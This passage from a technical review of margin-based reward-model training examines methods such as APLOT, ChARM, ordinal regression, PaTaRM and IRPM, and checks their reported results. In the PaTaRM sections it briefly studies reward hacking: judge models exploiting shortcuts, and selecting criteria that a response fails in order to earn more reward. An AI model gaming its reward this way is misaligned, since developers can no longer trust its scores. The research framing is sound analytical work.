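| Different, wrong order | 0.60 | −3 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Compared with a fixed margin, the adaptive margin mostly lets separated pairs saturate.

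The transport step minimizes total cost, so it favors rejected responses that are unlike the chosen one and already score far below it. A pair's margin therefore depends partly on easy comparisons with answers to other prompts. These comparisons may mean little, because the plain loss doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare.

The size of the margins is also unclear. In the published formulas, the weights for each chosen response sum to 1/N in a batch of N pairs. Since no cost exceeds 1, margins in a batch of 128 would be at most 0.008, and the loss would be almost identical to the plain loss. The code presumably rescales the weights. A simpler variant, PointMargin, adds up the costs without weights. With an average cost of 0.5, its margins in the same batch would be about 64, and the gradient would hardly ever shrink.

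A deeper problem is that two responses may be similar either because they are about equally good or because they differ by one word that makes one of them wrong. A large margin suits the second case, but in the first it pushes apart the rewards of nearly equal responses, the same flaw a uniform margin has. Mohri and Zhong's scaled margin, which also brought gains, instead shrinks as responses become more similar.

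### APLOT's results

Li and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 40,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback dataset. They tested it on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on three benchmarks that differ from the training data. The table gives accuracy in percent. The regularized model has no margin but is also trained to keep predicting text.

| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
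|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 66.1 |
| Regularized | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| APLOT | 73.8 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 73.2 |

The paper gives APLOT's RewardBench average as 74.1, but its four category scores average 73.2. The other rows have no such discrepancy.

The gains of 5 to 11 points over the plain loss are much larger than those from Llama 2's margin. On the 1,000 Unified-Feedback test pairs, the standard error of a difference is about 2 points, so the choice of test pairs is unlikely to explain the 5-point gain. However, the paper reports no repeated runs. It also takes its three baseline rows from another team's paper, so any difference in how the two teams trained their models also affects the measured gain. About 60% of the RewardBench gain comes from Safety, which rose from 59.9 to 80.8. Three regularized models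 without margins had already scored 70 to 78 on Safety.

A closer comparison uses Skywork's data and Llama-3.1-8B. APLOT scored 92.1 on RewardBench, while Skywork's own model, trained with the plain loss, scored 92.5. On RM-Bench, APLOT led 71.7 to 70.1. Li and colleagues then trained Skywork's finished model further with APLOT and reported 94.4 on RewardBench. But the category scores average 93.4, so the gain is 0.9 points, not 1.9, and 0.9 is little more than one standard error. They had no control model given the same extra training with the plain loss.

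In another test, on 40,000 of Skywork's pairs, APLOT passed 90% validation accuracy within half an epoch, while the baselines had difficulty reaching that level in a full epoch. PointMargin was almost as fast as APLOT. If PointMargin's margins are as large as its formula implies, a training signal that never fades may matter more here than fitting the margin to each pair.

Li and colleagues also corrupted 20% of the training labels. APLOT then averaged 76.2% on three test sets, compared with 72.4% for the plain loss and 75.2% for the best competing variant. Most of its lead over that variant comes from a 2.6-point difference on HHH-Alignment. The published HHH-Alignment scores are consistent with a test set of 192 pairs, in which case the difference would be five pairs.

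A PPO policy trained on APLOT's scores averaged 58.6 on nine benchmarks, compared with 56.9 for one trained on the scores of Skywork's reward model. The largest gain was 6.1 points on a coding test, and the largest loss was 3.2 points on trivia questions. With only one policy per reward model, the average difference could be due to chance.

### ChARM: a margin from the model's own predictions

Role-playing is a more subjective task, because people can reasonably disagree about which reply suits a character. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, use what they call an act-adaptive margin to deal with doubtful labels. It relies on the fact that a reward model built from a language model can still predict text. The margin is

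M = L(rejected) − L(chosen),

where L is the negative log-probability that the model gives to a reply. If the model finds the chosen reply more natural, M is positive and training demands a wider gap. If it finds the rejected reply more natural, M is negative and training demands less. At a gap of 1, the push is 0.73 when M = 2 and only 0.05 when M = −2.

APLOT corrects the model most strongly on pairs that are difficult for it, while ChARM mostly ignores pairs whose labels the model rates as unlikely. This protects ChARM from wrong labels but also weakens the correction when the label is right and the model is wrong. Fang and colleagues add a text-prediction term to the loss so that the model doesn't get worse at recognizing good replies during training.

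The published formula sums log-probabilities over the tokens in a reply, so length affects the margin. If the rejected reply has 50 extra tokens with a loss of 1 each, M rises by 50, which is far larger than any ordinary score gap. Averaging over tokens would avoid this.

Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over the plain Bradley-Terry model in ranking preferences, without an error range. That figure is for the whole ChARM method, which also expands the training data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the margin. They started with 4,600 expert-labeled pairs on how attractive a character's replies were and 4,873 on consistency with the character's background. A first reward model then sorted 20,000 unlabeled pairs by the sum of the score gap and M. The pairs with the highest sums went straight into training, while other language models made the rejected replies worse in the pairs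 with the lowest sums.

### Asking which preference is stronger

People who agree on which response is better may still rate the difference inconsistently. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) therefore propose showing annotators two preferences, such as A over B and C over D, and asking which is stronger. If A over B is stronger, the reward model should score A and B further apart than C and D.

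The loss for the stronger preference is −log σ(Δ_s − Δ_w), where Δ_s is its gap and Δ_w is the current gap of the weaker preference. Training treats Δ_w as a constant because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. For stability, the method limits Δ_w to between 0 and 10 and computes it from a slowly updated copy of the model.

This margin grows as training widens the gaps. If both gaps are 5, the stronger preference gets a push of 0.5, compared with 0.007 under the plain loss. If the weaker preference's gap is 2, the push on the stronger one is 0.05. A preference therefore saturates only when its gap is much larger than the gaps of weaker preferences.

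Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea with DPO, in which the same network classifies pairs and writes responses. Their dataset, UltraFeedback, contains responses scored by language models, and they used the differences between these scores to decide which preference was stronger. They paired preferences for comparison in two ways. Iterative sampling uses each preference twice as the stronger one. Random sampling pairs preferences at random, so the strongest preferences are used as the stronger one about four times on average and the weakest almost never.

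The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B, with intervals from six training runs. Correlation is the Pearson correlation between the model's gaps and the true score differences. The win rates are based on scores from a larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Accuracy | Correlation | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2 ± 0.2% | 0.29 | – |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2 ± 0.3% | 0.29 | 54.9 ± 0.3% |
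| Margin from true scores | 71.9 ± 0.3% | 0.34 | 61.3 ± 1.2% |
| Weighted by true scores | 72.1 ± 0.2% | 0.34 | 53.7 ± 0.6% |
| Comparisons, iterative | 80.0 ± 0.4% | 0.24 | 57.8 ± 0.9% |
| Comparisons, random | 71.1 ± 0.2% | 0.36 | 62.4 ± 1.1% |

### Better classification, worse responses

Iterative sampling gives by far the best accuracy, but random sampling gives a better policy. Both differences are much larger than the variation between runs. The same pattern appeared with an 8-billion-parameter model, although those results have no intervals. Iterative sampling reached 82% accuracy and a 56% win rate, compared with 71% and 63% for random sampling.

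Chittepu and colleagues found that the iterative version gets more weak preferences right but fewer strong ones. Each pair counts equally toward accuracy, so accuracy rises if the gains outnumber the losses. But the reward model's errors probably harm a policy more on pairs with a large difference in quality than on pairs with a small one.

They attribute the difference between the two versions to how often each uses weak preferences. That can't explain the 9-point gain over plain DPO, which also uses every preference equally often. The strength labels don't seem to explain it either. When the researchers flipped half of these labels at random, which made them uninformative, the iterative version's accuracy rose slightly, while win rates fell. This resembles the shuffling test that the Llama 2 experiments lacked, and it suggests that strength information helps the policy more than it helps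 accuracy. However, flipping labels also makes the iterative version train more often on weak preferences, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of strength information.

The random version's lead over a margin from true scores is less certain. Its win rate was 1.1 points higher, but the two intervals overlap. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of responses, it scored 14.2 ± 1.1% against 12.4 ± 0.7%, and the intervals meet at 13.1%. The comparisons doubled the amount of training, but the baselines didn't close the gap even after a second training pass, when the best of them reached 59.5%.

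In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini judged which preferences were stronger in a set of 5,000. The random version had a win rate of 62.2 ± 1.8%, compared with 56.9 ± 1.5% for margins from true scores, a difference larger than the variation between runs. The random version's accuracy was no better than plain DPO's. Neither test used human annotators, so we still don't know whether people find these comparisons easier than ratings.

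The paper also claims a 17-point advantage in win rate (77% against 60%) on a small dataset of 7,500 preferences. That result uses four comparisons per preference. With one comparison per preference, which matches the baseline's amount of training, the random version reached 57% and did worse than the margin from true scores. The trade-off between accuracy and policy quality also nearly vanished on this dataset. With two comparisons per preference, the iterative version had 67% accuracy and a 68% win rate, while the random version had 66% accuracy and a 71% win rate.

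### An ordinal model of graded labels

Afsharrad and colleagues object to hand-set margins like Llama 2's because they aren't derived from a model of how people give graded ratings, whereas the plain loss is derived from a model of how people choose between two responses. This is a more basic problem than the margins' arbitrary size. At a gap of 3, for example, σ(Δ − m) is 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 for the four ratings under Llama 2's large setting. These add up to 3.06, so they can't be the probabilities of the four ratings, since an annotator picks only one.

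Their alternative is ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The HelpSteer datasets have seven ratings, from −3 (much worse) through 0 (about equal) to 3 (much better). Six thresholds, written ζ, divide the possible score gaps into seven bands. For a positive rating k, the model sets

P(rating k) = σ(ζ_(k+1) − Δ) − σ(ζ_k − Δ),

and ζ_4 is infinite because no rating is higher than 3. Training learns the thresholds along with the scores. In the symmetric version, the negative thresholds mirror the positive ones, so there are only three to learn. As with the plain loss on separable data, the scores and thresholds could grow without limit, so the method adds a penalty on large thresholds.

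If the positive thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and the gap is 1, the model assigns a probability of 12% to "much better", 26% to "better", 24% to "slightly better", 20% to "about equal", and 18% to the three negative ratings combined.

The push on the gap is σ(ζ_(k+1) − Δ) + σ(ζ_k − Δ) − 1. For a "slightly better" pair, it reaches zero at a gap of 1, the middle of the band. At a gap of 3 it is −0.74, which narrows the gap, whereas a margin loss with m = 1 would still widen it. For a "much better" pair, the push is σ(ζ_3 − Δ), the same as in a margin loss with m = ζ_3.

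This weakens the objection to margins. If m equals the lower threshold for a rating, the margin loss is the negative log-probability that the annotator gives at least that rating. But the loss doesn't cap the reward difference, so a slight preference can grow into a strong one.

The table compares the symmetric ordinal model with the margin and weighted losses, using the average benchmark scores in percent.

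| Data and base model | RewardBench, margin | RewardBench, weighted | RewardBench, ordinal | RM-Bench, margin | RM-Bench, weighted | RM-Bench, ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama-3.1-8B | 80.2 | 75.7 | 84.3 | 65.7 | 62.1 | 65.1 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral-7B | 74.9 | 80.0 | 77.9 | 60.7 | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr-7B | 76.8 | 78.1 | 76.8 | 62.5 | 60.5 | 63.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.6 |
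| HelpSteer3, Mistral-7B | 72.7 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 62.0 | 58.4 | 60.1 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr-7B | 70.7 | 73.0 | 76.4 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 61.5 |

The ordinal model beats the margin loss in 9 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 3.1 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on RM-Bench. It also beats the weighted loss in 9 of 12, by about 1.8 points on each benchmark. These scores have no error bars, but another experiment gives some idea of the noise. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted 25% to 100% of the ratings by one level, the RewardBench average ranged from 80.8 to 84.6, compared with 84.3 for the original ratings. They describe this as essentially unchanged, and by that standard an average lead of 3.1 points isn't clearly an improvement.

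They also report that the ordinal model makes less severe mistakes than the model trained with the plain loss. On RewardBench, the average gap on misordered pairs fell from 3.83 to 0.50. But the penalty on thresholds also limits the scale of the scores, which makes every mistake look less severe. A fair comparison would divide each model's gap by its typical gap on correctly ordered pairs.

The number of mistakes reportedly fell from 433 to 282, which is hard to reconcile with the category scores. Those scores imply about 220 mistakes outside Reasoning, so a total of 282 would leave only about 60 among the 1,431 Reasoning pairs. The model's reported accuracy of 80.4% on those pairs implies about 280.

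### MARS: more data where the gap is small

*MARS* (Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon, 2026) changes the training data instead of the loss. It uses "margin" to mean the observed score gap. The method finds the pairs with small gaps, creates additional training pairs from them, retrains the reward model and repeats the process. Well-separated pairs get little or no new data, so the method does not try to prevent saturation on them.

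Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that their strategy raises the average curvature of the plain loss. The curvature measures how much a pair helps to estimate the score gap Δ. It equals σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), which is 0.25 for a tied pair, 0.045 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. A new pair with a gap near zero is therefore about five times as informative as one with a gap of 3.

A margin would push apart the rewards of two nearly equal responses, whereas more data can show that the gap between them really is small. More data has this benefit only if it includes new judgments. If the added pairs only rephrase the old responses and keep the old label, a wrong label is copied to all of them, and labels are most likely to be wrong when the gap is small.

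Bhattacharjee and colleagues report consistent gains from MARS over adding data evenly across all pairs. They also used the resulting reward models to train two small language models, which had win rates of 52% to 58% against models trained using even augmentation or West-of-N, an earlier augmentation method. A 58% win rate is two standard errors above chance after about 160 independent comparisons, but a 52% win rate needs about 2,500.

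## PaTaRM: bonuses for wider score gaps in generative reward models

Training a generative reward model by reinforcement learning involves no loss curve for a margin to shift, so a developer who wants wider score gaps has to reward them directly. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, tried a small margin bonus and concluded that it keeps training stable. Without it, their model with 8 billion parameters collapsed. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, found nearly the reverse. Their training was stable with a fixed reward for the right order but collapsed when the reward kept growing with the gap. The two findings are compatible if stability depends on the extra reward no longer growing beyond some gap, but that would not explain why PaTaRM's model collapsed without the bonus.

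### How PaTaRM rewards a judgment

PaTaRM scores one response at a time on a scale of 0 to 10. It starts with a fixed list of criteria for the type of task, adds its own, judges the response on each, and gives an overall score. In one example, a user wanted an easy way to clean a showerhead. Scoring each answer separately, the model gave 8.3 to one that described soaking the showerhead in vinegar and 4.8 to one that suggested a brush.

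The reinforcement learning stage used about 21,000 preference pairs and no target scores. For each pair, the model writes several judgments of the chosen response and the same number of the rejected one. PaTaRM then compares every single score with the other response's average:

- A judgment of the chosen response earns f(δ) if its score is above the rejected response's average, and 0 otherwise.
- A judgment of the rejected response earns f(δ) if its score is below the chosen response's average, and 0 otherwise.

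Here δ is the distance between the score and that average. Jian and colleagues tested two versions of f. The constant version gives a reward of 1.3 for any gap in the right direction. The graded version gives 1.2 for a gap of up to 2 and 1.4 for a wider one, so the margin bonus is 0.2. They chose 2 as the threshold because they had already used it to select reliable pairs for an earlier stage of training. Both versions also subtract 1 or 1.5 for output in the wrong format.

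Suppose the model scores the chosen response 8, 7, 6 and 5 (average 6.5) and the rejected response 3, 4, 5 and 8 (average 5).

| Response judged | Score | Other response's average | Gap | Constant reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Chosen | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Chosen | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Chosen | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected | 3 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
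| Rejected | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Rejected | 5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Rejected | 8 | 6.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

### What GRPO does with a small bonus

Under GRPO, which PaTaRM uses, a bonus of 0.2 can matter as much as the 1.2 that a judgment earns for being on the right side. GRPO normalizes each reward within its group, and the result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each judgment. In the table, the four judgments of one response form a group.

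| Rewards in the group | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1.3, 1.3 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| 1.2, 1.2, 1.4, 1.4 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 1.2, 1.2, 1.4 | −1.71, 0.45, 0.45, 0.81 |
| 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, the model is right every time under the constant reward, so it learns nothing from the pair, which is called abrupt saturation. In the third row, it is also right every time, but two judgments have a gap above 2. The difference between narrow and wide gaps produces advantages as large as those produced by the difference between wrong and right judgments in the second row. Without division by the standard deviation, these advantages would be 0.1 instead of 0.65.

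The size of the bonus therefore hardly matters in a group without mistakes. Rewards of 1.29 and 1.31 would give the same advantages as 1.2 and 1.4. When the group contains a mistake, as in the fourth row, the mistake has the largest effect on the advantages, and the bonus only accounts for the difference between 0.81 and 0.45. So the graded reward mostly teaches the model the right order early in training, and mostly to exceed a gap of 2 once mistakes are rare.

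The bonus saturates too. The advantages are zero again if all four judgments are right and their score gaps are either all above the threshold or all below it.

The drawback is that GRPO makes two correct judgments in the third row less likely. If the chosen response deserves only one point more than the rejected one, a judgment with a one-point gap is accurate, but training discourages that judgment whenever another sample has too wide a gap.

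### The collapse of the 8B model

With the constant reward, the 8B model suffered what Jian and colleagues call a catastrophic collapse late in training. They report this only for the 8B model. The 14B model trained at half the learning rate, so even a stable 14B run with the constant reward would not show that larger models avoid this collapse.

PaTaRM attributes this to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn reward without doing the intended task. A barely higher score earns the full 1.3, so the model can rely on shortcuts and gets no extra reward for learning features that would justify a wider gap. The gaps then shrink ("margin decay") until small errors can reverse the order. PaTaRM argues that the graded reward prevents this by giving more reward for a larger difference in quality.

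The constant reward does not favor narrow gaps, however. It is the same for any width as long as the order is right, and it counteracts narrowing once mistakes appear. Suppose the scores for a chosen response average 1 point above the rejected average, with a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of them fall below the rejected average and get no reward, and GRPO trains the model away from them. A narrow gap is stable only if the scores hardly vary. A model that always scored the chosen response exactly half a point higher would get full reward on its training pairs, and might well fail on new ones. This is probably the most charitable reading of margin decay.

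Testing this would require the score gaps from the run that collapsed. Jian and colleagues track scores on the RewardBench validation set in an appendix, but they don't say which of the two rewards was used in the run they tracked.

| Model | Training step | Chosen average | Rejected average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0 | 7.77 | 4.54 | 3.22 |
| 8B | 112 | 5.91 | 1.79 | 4.12 |
| 8B | 160 | 6.66 | 2.04 | 4.62 |
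| 14B | 0 | 7.91 | 4.38 | 3.53 |
| 14B | 160 | 6.74 | 2.58 | 4.16 |

If this was the graded reward, the table cannot show what happened to the gaps without the bonus. If it was the constant reward, the wider gaps contradict the explanation.

Training did not simply inflate the scores, which is what the table was meant to check. The average scores of chosen and rejected responses both fell, and the gap widened because the rejected average fell further. By step 112, the 8B model gave the average chosen response almost two points less than at the start. The reward depends only on comparisons, so subtracting a point from every score does not change it. A developer who uses a fixed cutoff, such as accepting every response that scores at least 7, would have to reset it after training.

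Models that write their own criteria may also widen the gap by applying different criteria to each response. In the showerhead example, the model judged the rejected answer on comprehensiveness and gave it a 4, but did not apply that criterion to the chosen answer. This had little effect on the scores, but a model that is rewarded more for giving a weak response a low score can learn to select criteria that the response fails, as well as to judge it more strictly on the same criteria.

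### Other explanations for the collapse

Abrupt saturation could cause a collapse even if gaps don't shrink. As the model learns the order of most pairs, the constant reward produces no update on them, so the remaining updates come from pairs the model still gets wrong, some of which are mislabeled. The graded reward would dilute the influence of the mislabeled pairs, because correctly ordered pairs keep contributing to updates as long as their gaps vary around 2.

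PaTaRM's data selection makes this more plausible. Another language model judged each pair eight times, and Jian and colleagues kept the pairs that it ordered correctly between one and six times. This removes the easy pairs but keeps those the model ordered correctly only once, and a pair that a competent judge gets "wrong" seven times out of eight may be mislabeled.

One of their experiments counts against label errors as the cause of the collapse. Flipping 10% to 20% of the labels at random raised PaTaRM's peak accuracy. They suggest that the noise disrupted shortcuts the model would otherwise have used, which fits their explanation of the collapse. But they compared peak accuracies, and the collapse came late in training, so label errors could still lower accuracy after the peak.

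A model can also train on order alone without collapsing. The same paper includes an ordinary pairwise judge, which sees both responses and predicts which is better, so it has no score gap to widen. Its RewardBench accuracy rose from 81.4% to 87.2% at step 128 and was still 86.5% at step 160.

Finally, the collapse may have been due to chance. Reinforcement learning runs can fail for reasons unrelated to the change being tested, and Jian and colleagues don't report repeated runs of this comparison.

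### Nearly the same reward without a collapse

Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling (IRPM) also uses preference pairs to train a generative model that scores single responses. In the version Song and colleagues prefer, a judgment earns 1 if its score is on the right side of the other response's average and −1 if not. They normalize the judgments of each response separately. If PaTaRM does the same, then without a required gap this reward is equivalent to PaTaRM's constant reward, except for the penalties for bad formatting, because GRPO's normalization turns 1 and −1 into the same advantages as 1.3 and 0.

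They trained Qwen3-8B, the model that collapsed in PaTaRM's test. The table gives accuracy in percent on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs.

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 73.1 | 62.0 |
| Fixed reward for the right order | 77.5 | 68.3 |
| Fixed reward, wider gap required for strong preferences | 77.9 | 70.0 |

The fixed reward in the middle row has no bonus and no required gap, and training with it raised both scores. The training curves fluctuated more than in the last row, but Song and colleagues report no collapse. They used ten times PaTaRM's learning rate and made more than 400 updates, compared with PaTaRM's roughly 160, so neither a lower learning rate nor a shorter run explains why their results differ from PaTaRM's.

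The data might explain the different results. Song and colleagues used human preferences from HelpSteer3-Preference and dropped the slight ones, leaving about 21,000 pairs. PaTaRM took its pairs from a mixture of public datasets, many with labels from models, and filtered out those that were easy to judge. Clear, human-labeled pairs leave fewer wrong labels for a saturated model to learn from. Comparing two papers is not a controlled test, but the comparison is hard to reconcile with the view that a constant reward is inherently unstable.

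IRPM's tests of group size are also relevant to saturation. If each judgment is independently right 90% of the time, all the judgments in a group are right 81% of the time with two samples, 66% with four and 43% with eight, so larger groups leave fewer pairs without an update. Average accuracy on the two benchmarks rose from 71.6% with two samples to 74.0% with four, then fell to 73.7% with eight. The lack of improvement from four to eight suggests that groups without an update were not the main obstacle.

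A reward that doesn't increase once the two scores are in the right order leaves some scores too close to be useful. IRPM's 32B model gave both responses exactly the same score in 8.2% of test pairs. Averaging two sampled scores per response reduced this to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced it to 0.47%. Averaging eight also raised average accuracy across four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%. A developer can therefore separate near-ties without rewarding wider gaps, but each score takes more computation.

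### Paying for the gap without limit

Song and colleagues also tested a reward taken directly from the Bradley-Terry model. The reward for each judgment of the chosen response is the average of σ(s_c − s_r) over the sampled judgments of the rejected response, where s_c and s_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The reward for each judgment of the rejected response is the average of the same quantity over the sampled judgments of the chosen response. The reward always rises as the gap widens, but by less and less.

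This design was the only one of five that failed. With the 32B model, the spread among scores for the same response kept growing until training collapsed. Song and colleagues attribute the failure to a reward that favors a wider gap even when the order is already right, and to GRPO's normalization, which amplifies the differences.

To see how strong the second effect is, suppose the rejected response gets a 3 in every judgment and the chosen response gets 6, 7, 8 and 9.

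| Score | Gap | Reward σ(gap) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.953 | −1.64 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.92 |

The four rewards differ by less than 0.05 because the logistic curve is almost flat at these gaps. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which scales these small differences back up. In a scalar model trained with the plain loss, the gradient shrinks as the gap widens, so the gap grows more slowly. GRPO's division removes this slowdown, so the scores keep moving until they reach the ends of the scale.

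Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in reward models for images. In *Think Before You Score*, they first tried a reward of σ((s_c − s_r − m)/τ), where m is a margin and τ a temperature. Scores for preferred images rose and scores for the others fell, even on pairs that were already in the right order. They call this score polarization. The margin didn't prevent it because a wider gap still always received a higher reward.

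PaTaRM's graded reward avoids this because it has only one step, so a gap of 3 and a gap of 9 both earn 1.4. The average gaps reported in its appendix grew by 0.6 to 1.4 points during training, and the chosen scores did not climb toward 10. PaTaRM's success is therefore not evidence that a bonus should keep growing with the gap, nor does the collapse in IRPM count against a capped bonus.

### Requiring a gap instead of rewarding one

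Bai and colleagues replaced the polarizing reward with a fixed one. In their Thinking Reward Model, a judgment gets a reward of 1 if its score differs from the other image's average score by more than m in the right direction, and 0 otherwise. They set m to 0.05, so a small gap is enough. They trained on about 4,000 pairs, balanced across easy, medium and hard comparisons.

They also put the judgments of both images into one group before normalizing. Suppose all four judgments of the preferred image are right, but only two of the four for the other image. With separate groups, the judgments of the preferred image get advantages of zero. In a joint group of eight, each right judgment gets 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so the model also learns from its correct judgments of the preferred image. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero with either grouping, and the model learns nothing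 from the pair.

Requiring a large gap can give correctly ordered judgments the same reward as wrong ones, whereas a bonus for wider gaps still separates them. For example, if four judgments have gaps of −1, 1, 1 and 3 and the required gap is 2, their rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The first three all get an advantage of −0.58, though two of them have the order right. PaTaRM's graded reward gives advantages of −1.71, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.81. With a required gap of only 0.05, few judgments have the right order but too small a gap.

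IRPM's required gap depends on the human label, much like Llama 2's margins. It is 0 when annotators called the chosen response "better" and 1 when they called it "much better". Compared with requiring no gap, this raised the average of the two benchmark scores by 1.1 points. Most of the gain came from JudgeBench, where the score rose by 1.7 points, or six pairs. Dropping the slight preferences from the training data had added 2.2 points to the average.

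In another of IRPM's designs, the required gap depends on how much the judgments vary. A score has to clear the 95% confidence interval around the other response's average. With four judgments, that means a gap of about 1.6 if the standard deviation is 1, and 0.4 if it is 0.25. Song and colleagues found this version less effective than comparing with the average alone, which they attribute to so few judgments earning a reward.

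### Wide gaps and accurate gaps

All of these rewards treat a wider gap as at least as good as a narrower one. An alternative is to reward the model for producing the correct gap. This requires a reference, such as a human rating of preference strength, but it penalizes a gap that is too wide as much as one that is too narrow.

Suppose a pair has a true gap of 1, and four judgments of the chosen response have gaps of 0.5, 1, 1 and 3. The table compares the advantages of these judgments under four rewards. The last is an accuracy reward, equal to minus the distance between the judgment's gap and the true gap.

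| Gap | Constant | Graded, threshold of 2 | σ(gap) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.14 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.24 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.24 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.61 | −1.68 |

The graded and σ rewards both train the model to write more judgments like the last one, which overstates the difference by two points. The accuracy reward trains it to write fewer of them, and the constant reward provides no training signal.

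RubricRM's reward depends on how well the model's score gap matches a reference gap. NVIDIA used a similar reward for its generative models in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

Rewarding accuracy, like adding a margin bonus, can help with groups that produce no update. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (October 2026), all the samples chose the same side in 78% of groups. If only the verdict is rewarded, every sample in such a group gets the same reward, whether the shared verdict is right or wrong. The developers added a calibration term, which keeps a gradient in these groups. If 78% is typical, abrupt saturation is a large practical problem for judges rewarded only for their verdicts.

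GRPO also magnifies small differences under an accuracy reward. If four judgments miss the true gap by 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Here the magnified differences pull the scores toward a fixed target rather than to the ends of the scale. The weakness of this approach is that the target can be wrong. A reference gap of 3 for a pair that deserves 1 trains the model to exaggerate, just as a margin bonus would, and annotators disagree more about the strength of a preference than about its direction. Neither PaTaRM nor IRPM compared a reward for wider gaps with a reward for accurate gaps on the same pairs.

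## What wider score gaps change when the reward model is used

A wider score gap matters only if the method that uses the scores responds to it. The size of the gap doesn't affect best-of-N sampling. It affects reinforcement learning, but common algorithms cancel part of the effect.

### Best-of-N sampling

If a reward model scores four responses to a prompt 1, 2, 3 and 6, best-of-N returns the fourth. It would return the same response if the scores were 2, 4, 6 and 12, or 1, 2, 3 and 100. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that orders every pair correctly is optimal for best-of-N, however narrow its score gaps. A margin can improve best-of-N only by correcting the order of some responses, which would raise pairwise accuracy on those responses.

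### GRPO

For the same scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the group's average is 3 and its standard deviation is 1.87, so GRPO's advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Doubling the scores doubles both the standard deviation and each score's distance from the average, so the advantages stay the same.

An uneven change in the scores does not cancel out. If a margin raises only the top score, from 6 to 12, the advantages become −0.80, −0.57, −0.34 and 1.71. Training now discourages the third response, which it previously neither encouraged nor discouraged. In a group of two, widening the gap has no effect, because the advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the scores are equal.

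A uniform stretch can also matter if the developer adds another reward before normalizing. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turn rankings into rewards and add 1 for the correct format when the policy writes out its reasoning. They multiplied the ranking reward by factors from 0.05 to 10. The policy did about equally well with factors from 0.05 to 0.5, and worse above 1. They suggest that large factors amplify noise, but GRPO's division would remove a uniform amplification. If these runs included the format reward, a likelier cause is that the ranking reward, which runs from 0 to 70 with eight responses and a factor of 10, left the format reward with little influence.

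### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting

Many reinforcement learning setups maximize the average score minus λD, where D measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Doubling every score gives

2r − λD = 2(r − (λ/2)D),

so the best policy is the one that the original scores would give with half the penalty.

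That policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model writes two responses equally often, their scores differ by 1, and λ is 1. The best policy then writes the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. Doubling the gap to 2 raises this to 88%, and so does halving λ instead. A developer can therefore reproduce or undo the effect of a uniform stretch in scores by changing λ.

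Uneven widening is harder to undo. Take three equally likely responses with scores of 0, 1 and 2. With λ = 1, the best policy produces the top response 67% of the time and the middle one 24%. Suppose a margin moves the upper two scores away from the lowest, giving 0, 3 and 4, and the developer doubles λ because the range has doubled. The top response falls to 57% and the middle one rises to 35%. Llama 2's split score distribution could cause the same problem after whitening.

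### Why narrow gaps can slow a policy down

The main argument for wider gaps comes from Razin and colleagues' analysis of this penalized objective. Training makes a response more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt, and less likely if it scores below. When the policy's likely responses all have nearly the same score, they provide little training signal, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

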